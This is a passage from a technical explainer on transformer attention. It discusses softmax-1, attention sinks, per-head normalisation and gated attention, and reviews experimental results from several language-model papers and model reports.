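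The harm would return if the regression problem were changed so that each prompt posed only one of two tasks and the model had to answer through one shared output. Two heads that each specialise in one task would both need a sizeable output weight, so each would add noise on prompts for the other task. With the same dimensions and number of examples, and equal positive output weights, the equations give a minimum error of about 0.42, twice the earlier value.

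Even then, the noise would fade with more examples, because a regression head averages over many of them. Cui, Ren and colleagues (2024) show in *Superiority of Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Linear Regression* that the prediction loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples for both single-head and multi-head attention, with a smaller constant for multi-head attention. By contrast, a head in the single-location task has to pick out one token, and if it picks the wrong one, extra tokens in the sequence do not average out the mistake.

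### Normalising each head separately

Softmax-1 and attention sinks both let a head reduce its own output on inputs where it has nothing to add. Some architectures then rescale the heads' outputs, which can undo this. RMSNorm, the most common method in recent language models, divides a vector $r$ of $d$ components by its root mean square:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(r)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{r_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} r_j^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

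Here $\gamma_i$ is a learned gain, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If $r$ becomes 20 times smaller, so does the denominator, and the result hardly changes. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the components and usually adds a learned constant at the end, but rescaling $r$ hardly changes its result either.

Suppose the root mean square is 1 for an active head's output and 0.05 for a deactivated head's output. Both outputs have the same number of components, and all gains are 1.

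| | Before | Each head separately | Both heads jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active head | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Deactivated head | 0.05 | 1 | 0.07 |

Separate normalisation makes the deactivated head's output as large as the active head's. Joint normalisation divides both outputs by the same number, 0.71, so the active head's output stays 20 times larger. The learned gains can shrink a head's output after separate normalisation, but they are fixed, like output weights, so a gain that shrinks the output when the head is deactivated also shrinks it when the head is active.

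If $\varepsilon$ is negligible, RMSNorm cancels any positive factor that multiplies its input. Normalising each head separately therefore removes the softmax-1 gate and turns softmax-1 exactly back into standard softmax. It would also cancel the factor by which Bayes-softmax rescales each head.

In the earlier example with two opposite heads, softmax-1 had an error of 0.011. Applying RMSNorm to each head separately raises the error to 0.50, even at the best output scale. This is higher than the 0.32 of standard softmax without RMSNorm, because the average of four noise tokens is half as large as a single token and RMSNorm doubles it. Normalising the two heads jointly gives an error of about 0.009.

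RetNet and the Differential Transformer both normalise each head separately. RetNet replaces softmax attention with a decaying memory, while the Differential Transformer subtracts one attention pattern from another. In RetNet, heads with different rates of decay produce outputs of different sizes, and separate normalisation evens them out. RetNet then multiplies the result by an input-dependent gate, which can still suppress a head's output because no later step rescales heads individually. Magneto, a Transformer variant, instead normalises the concatenated heads jointly before the output matrix.

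### Normalising the whole layer's output

In the Peri-LN arrangement of OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, RMSNorm acts on the heads' combined output. It keeps the heads' contributions in the same proportion to one another, so a single head can still be idle. This fits the results of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, who found many idle heads in OLMo-2-7B when they used indicators other than attention weight on the first token.

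When the number of active heads varies, the fixed output scale of softmax-1 causes an error that normalising the sum can also correct. In the earlier example with one or two active heads, normalising the concatenated heads before adding them would reduce the error from 0.10 to about 0.03, and normalising the sum would reduce it to zero.

Rescaling the sum can't separate signal from noise. For the two opposite heads under standard softmax, the relevant token has about four times the weight of each irrelevant one. Any rescaling preserves this ratio, so the error stays at 0.21 or more.

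A different problem arises when all the heads in a layer are idle on the same input. Suppose the token's existing vector has a root mean square of 1, and the idle heads' small leftover outputs add up to a vector with a root mean square of 0.05.

| What the layer normalises | Size of what the idle layer contributes |
|---|---|
| Only its input | 0.05 |
| The sum of its output and the existing vector, as in the original Transformer | 0.05 |
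| Its output, before adding it to the existing vector | 1 |

Output normalisation can make the remnants as large as the vector they are added to. The damage is smaller if that vector has grown over many layers. If its root mean square is 10, for instance, the remnants are a tenth of its size. A gain of 0.1 would also shrink the remnants, but it would shrink the layer's useful output on other inputs by the same factor.

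The constant $\varepsilon$ does little to stop normalisation from amplifying a layer's small outputs unless they are almost zero. With a typical value of $10^{-6}$ and a gain of 1, an output of size 0.05 is rescaled to almost exactly 1. An output of size 0.001 grows to 0.71, and one of size 0.0001 grows to 0.10.

A layer could avoid the amplification if one head wrote a large constant vector in a direction that later layers do not use. With a vector of size 1, the remnants would stay at about 0.05 after normalisation. A head could produce this vector by always attending to the first token, provided that token's value vector was not close to zero. The head would look idle from its attention weights, but removing it would harm the model.

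The OLMo 2 results are compatible with this idea. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose heads by first-token weight, they could zero very few in any version of OLMo 2. However, the share was about as low in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which normalise only the input to each layer, so OLMo 2's output normalisation may not be the cause.

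## What full-size models show about sinks, gates and idle heads

Under standard softmax, a head in a trained language model can output almost nothing by attending to a sink, but the single-location task has no sink. How much a real model would gain from softmax-1 or a similar change therefore depends on how well sinks already limit the output of its idle heads.

### How a softmax head switches off

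The sink is usually the first token of the sequence. In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured value vectors in several language models and found that the first token's vector is close to zero. Setting it to zero barely changed performance.

Call the first token number 0. If $v_0 \approx 0$, the head's output is

$$r \approx (1-a_0)\sum_{\ell \ge 1}\tilde a_\ell\, v_\ell, \qquad 1-a_0 = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,s_0-\mathrm{lse}}}$$

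Here $\tilde a_\ell$ are the weights that softmax would give the other tokens if the first one were absent, and $\mathrm{lse}$ is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. This is the softmax-1 gate with the first token's score $s_0$ in place of the learned bias. If the first token scores 8 and 100 other tokens score 0, the gate is 0.03 and the head outputs almost nothing. Raising one of those 100 scores to 12 increases the gate to 0.98.

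A sink token's score $s_0$ depends on the current token's query, so the threshold can vary from token to token, whereas the bias in softmax-1 is fixed after training.

The first token becomes the sink because of its position. In most language models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token is the only one that every other token can attend to. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) lifted this restriction for the first ten tokens of a small model, and a sink formed on the fifth token instead.

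### Taking the sink away

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, after trying to run models on very long texts. When they kept only the most recent 1,024 tokens to save memory, Llama-2-13B broke down as soon as the first tokens were gone, with a perplexity of 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks worked nearly as well (5.60), so the content of these tokens hardly matters.

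Without the sink, softmax must spread the full weight across the remaining tokens. In the example with 100 tokens scoring 0, the head's output becomes about 31 times larger. Removing the sink therefore forces heads that had nothing to contribute to produce full-size output. Pruning experiments set many such heads to zero with little effect on scores, at least on multiple-choice tests, so these heads seem to do far more harm when forced on than when removed, as the noise theory would predict.

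But the later layers had never received such outputs in training, and heads that were only partly closed also changed. The damage varied a lot between models. Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from 12.12 to 17.90 without the first tokens. The experiment shows that these models rely on their sinks, but not how noisy a model would be if it had learned to do without one.

### Registers and very large activations

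Vision transformers, which split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, have a related problem. Some patches with little information of their own get unusually large vectors, which spoils maps of the image's features. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) adds a few learned tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. Four registers increase computation by less than 2%. According to *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), models with registers keep or improve their classification accuracy. *ViT-5* (2026) includes four registers by default.

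A register has its own value vector, so attending to it can still add something to the output. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) compares the combined contribution of four trained registers with that of a single constructed token and finds a cosine similarity of 0.83. The paper suggests that the registers' main role may be to hold large activations. Registers thus clean up patches that the model had been using as storage, and that problem is separate from the noise that misdirected heads pass on.

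Language models also develop very large activations, especially at the first token. *Quantisation* saves memory by storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. Very large activations make this difficult because the bits must cover a wider range, so ordinary values lose precision. Kaul and colleagues found that storing the weights of a 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2 model in 4 bits raised its perplexity from 13.4 to 3,578.

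Sinks and these activations can each occur without the other. In a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, Kaul and colleagues found that softmax-1 nearly eliminated the sink and reduced the first token's largest activation from 7,018 to 1,134. At other tokens, the largest activation hardly changed (1,015 to 968). They attribute the remaining large activations to Adam, the standard optimiser, and removed them by using a modified version called OrthoAdam.

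Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* that putting gates on the value vectors cut the average of the largest activations across layers from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 30% of the attention.

### Why training concentrates the weights

A head could produce a constant or negligible output by spreading its weight over many tokens. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) offers a reason why training favours a single token instead. The paper studies one head whose scores $a_i$ and value vectors $v_i$ can all change. The output is $\beta = \sum_i s_i v_i$, where $s$ is the softmax of $a$, and the loss falls as the output moves in a fixed direction $\beta_*$.

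Let $u_i = v_i \cdot \beta_*$ measure how useful token $i$ is, and let $\bar u = \sum_j s_j u_j$ be the weighted average. Training by very small gradient steps then gives

$$\dot a_i = \gamma\, s_i\,(u_i - \bar u), \qquad \dot u_i = \gamma\,\lVert\beta_*\rVert^2\, s_i$$

where the dots denote rates of change and $\gamma$ is a positive factor that shrinks as the loss falls. A token with above-average usefulness gains score. A token with more weight becomes useful faster. Suppose two tokens start with equal weight and usefulness 0.2 and 0. The average is 0.1, so the first token's score rises and the second's falls at the same rate. The first token's value vector then grows faster, which widens the gap further.

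With the logistic loss, the two-class version of the loss used to train language models, all the weight provably ends up on one token. The total push, $\int \gamma\,dt$, grows without limit, though only logarithmically with time. With squared error it stays finite, so the weights become more concentrated but need not end up on one token. Replacing softmax with a separate sigmoid for each token removes the comparison with $\bar u$, and with it this concentration effect.

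In two 7-billion-parameter language models with matched settings and computation, heads in the softmax model concentrated their attention weight more than heads in the sigmoid model, which fits the theory.

The theory of Varre and colleagues explains why a head that needs a constant output would draw it from one token, but not how that output becomes close to zero. In their equations, the winning token's value vector keeps growing in the useful direction, whereas the sink token in a real language model has a value vector close to zero. Their proof also assumes that the gradient points along one fixed direction throughout training, although their experiments suggest that the effect survives without this condition.

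Concentrating its attention can make a misdirected head worse if there is no harmless token to attend to, as in the single-location task. Varre and colleagues show a related weakness in a text classifier where every token reveals the answer. With one layer and one softmax head, changing a single token often reversed the prediction. With more heads and layers, the effect gradually disappeared because different heads concentrated on different tokens. Heads that look redundant on clean inputs can therefore protect a model when inputs are altered.

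### Softmax-1 in trained language models

Kaul and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Llama 2 models from scratch with Miller's version of softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator. The table shows perplexity and the share of all pairs of head and current token in which the first token gets the most weight. For the two largest models, they changed the optimiser to OrthoAdam at the same time.

| Model | Perplexity, softmax → softmax-1 | First token gets most weight (%) |
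|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 60M | 31.9 → 31.6 | 48.9 → 2.1 |
| GPT-2, 130M | 22.9 → 22.7 | 52.7 → 2.4 |
| Llama 2, 130M | 17.4 → 17.2 | 10.5 → 1.6 |
| GPT-2, 350M (with OrthoAdam) | 16.4 → 16.3 | 57.9 → 2.1 |
| GPT-2, 1.4B (with OrthoAdam) | 13.4 → 13.3 | 64.8 → 3.3 |

The sinks almost vanish, and perplexity improves by at most about 1%. The main practical benefit is in quantisation. When the 1.4-billion-parameter model with both changes is stored in 4 bits, its perplexity rises by only 0.3 points.

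If softmax heads were adding much noise that softmax-1 could remove, the gain should have been larger. Most likely, the models could already turn a head off by having it attend to the first token, and the extra term just gave them another way to do it. The sinks disappeared when the extra term was added, which supports this. But a small gain is equally compatible with there being little noise in the first place.

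In an earlier experiment, softmax-1 did not stop a model from depending on its first tokens. Xiao and colleagues trained three models with 160 million parameters. The softmax-1 model had a perplexity of 19.90 on long text when they kept one initial token and 18.01 when they kept four. A model trained with a learned sink token at the start of every sequence reached 18.01 with only that token kept. The learned token has its own key and value, unlike the extra 1 in softmax-1's denominator, so the model can adjust the token's score to the query.

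### Learned sink terms

OpenAI's gpt-oss models use the version of softmax-1 with a learned bias for each head. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the bias lets a head "pay no attention to any tokens". The larger model has 36 layers of 64 heads, so the biases add 2,304 parameters to a model with 117 billion. The model card does not compare the design with one that lacks the bias.

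Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) does make that comparison. MiMo-V2-Flash has 48 layers, and in 39 of them each token can attend only to the latest 128 tokens. Xiaomi tested the design on a model with 32 billion parameters:

| Attention | MMLU | BBH | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 57.3 | 54.7 | 53.2 | 34.2 | 9.5 |
| Mostly 128-token windows, no learned sink | 54.9 | 52.4 | 52.8 | 36.9 | 8.9 |
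| Mostly 128-token windows, learned sink | 58.3 | 56.1 | 53.7 | 36.9 | 10.3 |

The learned sink raised MMLU by 3.4 points and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, by 3.7. This is better evidence for the noise theory than removing tokens from Llama-2, because the model without a sink had its whole training run to adapt. Beyond the first 128 tokens, its windowed heads could not attend to the first token. If they had no good substitute, they would have had to return irrelevant tokens at full weight.

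Xiaomi measured test scores, not what the heads added to the output. Heads may also have used punctuation or other uninformative tokens within the window as sinks. The GSM8K score didn't change. Xiaomi describes the theory of attention sinks as unsettled.

A learned sink helped much less in models where heads could still attend to the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a test of the gpt-oss design in a model whose heads attend to selected parts of the text, often including the beginning. The learned sink absorbed much of the attention weight in some heads, but in others the first token remained the main sink. Perplexity did not improve clearly or consistently, and the final design omits the learned sink.

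Fu and colleagues trained models with ordinary full attention at 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters and found a small gain from the learned sink. It reduced the loss per byte of text by 0.1% to 0.4% and raised average test scores by 0.7 to 0.9 points. In the 1-billion-parameter model, however, the whole gain in test scores came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the standard model scored only 47%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The average on the other nine tests dropped from 42.1 to 41.6.

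So the benefit seems to depend on whether heads can already attend to a token that works as a sink, as we would expect if learned sinks mainly replace the first token. The evidence is only a few comparisons between models that also differ in size, data and design.

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* describes the benefit much as the noise theory does, as a gate that suppresses a layer's contribution when its scores are diffuse. The formula supports this only for short inputs, because many low scores in a long input can also add up to open the gate.

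### Gates on each head's output

A gate can be computed directly from the current token instead of from the attention scores. In its simplest form, the layer multiplies the output of head $h$ by

$$g_h = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w_h \cdot x}}$$

where $x$ is the current token's vector after normalisation and $w_h$ is learned. Qiu and colleagues also tested a version with a separate gate for every component of the head's output. Their main model had 15 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion were active for any one token, and they trained it on 400 billion tokens.

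Without gates, this model had a perplexity of 6.026, and the first token received 46.7% of the attention. With a gate on every component, perplexity fell to 5.761 and the first token's share fell to 4.8%. Most gate values were close to zero, averaging 0.12. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the gates filter out context irrelevant to the current token, which is essentially the noise theory.

We can check this using the other variants they trained. The shares and the last column of the table are calculated or inferred from their results and definitions.

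| Change to the model | Perplexity | Share of the largest gain | Can it switch off one head on one input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate for every component of every head | 5.761 | 100% | Yes |
| One gate per head | 5.792 | 88% | Yes |
| One set of gates shared by all heads | 5.801 | 85% | No |
| RMSNorm on each head's output | 5.847 | 68% | No |
| Gates restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 5.900 | 48% | No |
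| Gates that ignore the input | 5.917 | 41% | No |
| 16 additional heads per layer | 5.953 | 28% | No |

One gate per head is almost exactly the fix that follows from the noise theory. It adds 1.6 million parameters and brings more than three times the gain of 16 extra heads, which add 201 million. But gates shared across heads do nearly as well, even though they scale the same component of every head by the same amount and so can't easily turn off one head while leaving the others on.

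The RMSNorm result is even harder to reconcile with the theory. Normalising each head separately should bring back the noise that a sink removes, as it did with softmax-1 in the example with two opposite heads. Here it instead improved the model by two thirds as much as the best gate. A real model may avoid the noise if its sink token has a substantial value vector, because an unneeded head then returns a constant that later layers can ignore. Even so, the result suggests that noise from misdirected heads was not this model's main problem.

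Qiu and colleagues favour another explanation for much of the gain. A head applies its value matrix and then its block of the output matrix, with only a weighted average in between, so the two matrices act as a single linear map of limited rank. A gate or a normalisation step between them makes the map non-linear, so the head can compute more. This would explain why RMSNorm helps. They also cite the finding that a gate placed after the output matrix had almost no effect (6.017). The noise theory predicts the same result, however, because the layer has already added the heads together by that point.

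After training, the gates that ignore the input are fixed numbers that the output matrix could absorb, so they add nothing to what the model can compute. Their gain of 0.109 must come from easier training or chance variation between runs, rather than from the non-linearity that Qiu and colleagues suggest. Some of the gain from the other gates could have the same source.

The best support for deactivation comes from the restricted gates. When a gate could not fall below 0.5, about half the gain disappeared and 45% of the attention went back to the first token. But restricting a gate this way also makes it less non-linear, so the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

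Gates also make training more stable. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, doubling the learning rate raised perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20 without gates, but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with them. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because smaller activations reduce rounding errors.

Gated models also did better on long inputs, but mainly when the input was longer than any in training. On the RULER benchmark, after an adjustment to the position encoding extended the limit to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 at that length and the ungated one 31.7. Before the adjustment, the gap between them narrowed from 1.7 points at 4,000 tokens to 0.3 at 32,000, where the scores were 79.8 and 79.5. Both lengths were within the trained range, so the gap should have widened if misdirected heads picked up more noise as irrelevant text accumulated.

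Fu and colleagues propose another explanation that covers both gates and learned sinks. To keep a high score for the first token, queries must stay close to its key and the keys of other tokens must stay away from it, which leaves less room to tell the other tokens apart. Two-dimensional projections of the queries and keys look more varied in gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next than in models with a first-token sink. However, these models differ in many other ways, and a two-dimensional projection can hide most of the structure.

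Two experiments are missing from these studies. The first would test the noise theory directly by finding inputs on which a particular head attends to irrelevant tokens, holding that head's gate open on only those inputs, and measuring the loss. The second would train a model with the gate fixed open from the start, to show how much of the noise the rest of the model can learn to remove.

### Idle heads as wasted capacity

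Switching heads off is a problem if the same heads are off nearly all the time. Fu and colleagues averaged each head's gate over many tokens. For models with no explicit gate, they used the attention weight outside the sink instead. In Llama-3.1-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-Next, some heads were active on almost every token, while many others contributed little. This imbalance grew during training under all three kinds of attention.

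They then added a penalty for uneven average use of the heads in a layer. The table gives the loss in bits per byte without and with the penalty.

| Model size | Standard softmax | Learned sink | One gate per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.8152 → 0.8123 | 0.8123 → 0.8116 | 0.8176 → 0.8121 |
| 1B | 0.7591 → 0.7562 | 0.7583 → 0.7567 | 0.7572 → 0.7547 |
| 2B | 0.7243 → 0.7198 | 0.7226 → 0.7202 | 0.7232 → 0.7197 |

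The penalty lowered the loss in all nine cases. At 1 and 2 billion parameters, adding it to standard softmax helped more than switching to a learned sink or a gate. Unused capacity therefore seems to raise these models' loss at least as much as any noise that a better gate could remove.

Heads can still switch off on some tokens under this penalty, because it applies to each head's average openness across tokens. If two heads are each fully open on a different half of the tokens, both averages are 0.5 and there is no penalty. If one is always open and the other always closed, the averages are 1 and 0 and the penalty is large. The penalty thus encourages heads to open on different tokens, which suits heads that are useful on different inputs. In the 2-billion-parameter models, the pattern of active heads varied more between data sets when Fu and colleagues used the penalty.

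Routing designs such as MoH, which selects heads for each token, build this turn-taking into the architecture. Such a design could score better for reasons other than the selection. Qiu and colleagues found that SwitchHead, which chooses among several experts inside the attention layer, kept much of its gain when they reduced it to a single expert. With one expert there is nothing to choose, so the gate only scales the values.

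### What released models use

Several large open-weight models now include learned sinks or gated attention. Fu and colleagues list gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4 as having learned sinks, and Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 as having gated attention. MiMo-V2-Flash, with 309 billion parameters, also has a learned sink. DeepSeek (2026) released DeepSeek-V4 in two sizes, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, so learned sinks are now used in models far larger than those in the controlled comparisons. Step 3.5 Flash has a gate on each head, and Kimi K3 uses gated attention in its 24 global layers.

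The developers' reasons are mostly practical. OpenAI wants heads to be able to attend to nothing, Xiaomi wants short windows without losing accuracy, and the Qwen team reports lower loss, steadier training and better results on long inputs. OpenAI's reason comes closest to the noise theory, but it doesn't show whether a head that must always attend to something does any measurable harm.

Adding a sink term does not guarantee that a model will use it. Fu and colleagues report that the first token still receives substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that gpt-oss might also keep relying on very large activations at the first token because its learned sink term has no value vector. A head that needs to add a constant to the output must still get it from a real token.

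Kimi K3 is harder to assess because three quarters of its layers use linear attention, which produces no distribution of weights over the tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) warns that K3's average sink weight could look small only because those layers are left out. It proposes reporting each global layer separately and comparing K3 with a gated model that has no linear layers, which would separate the effect of the gate from the effect of mixing linear and global layers.
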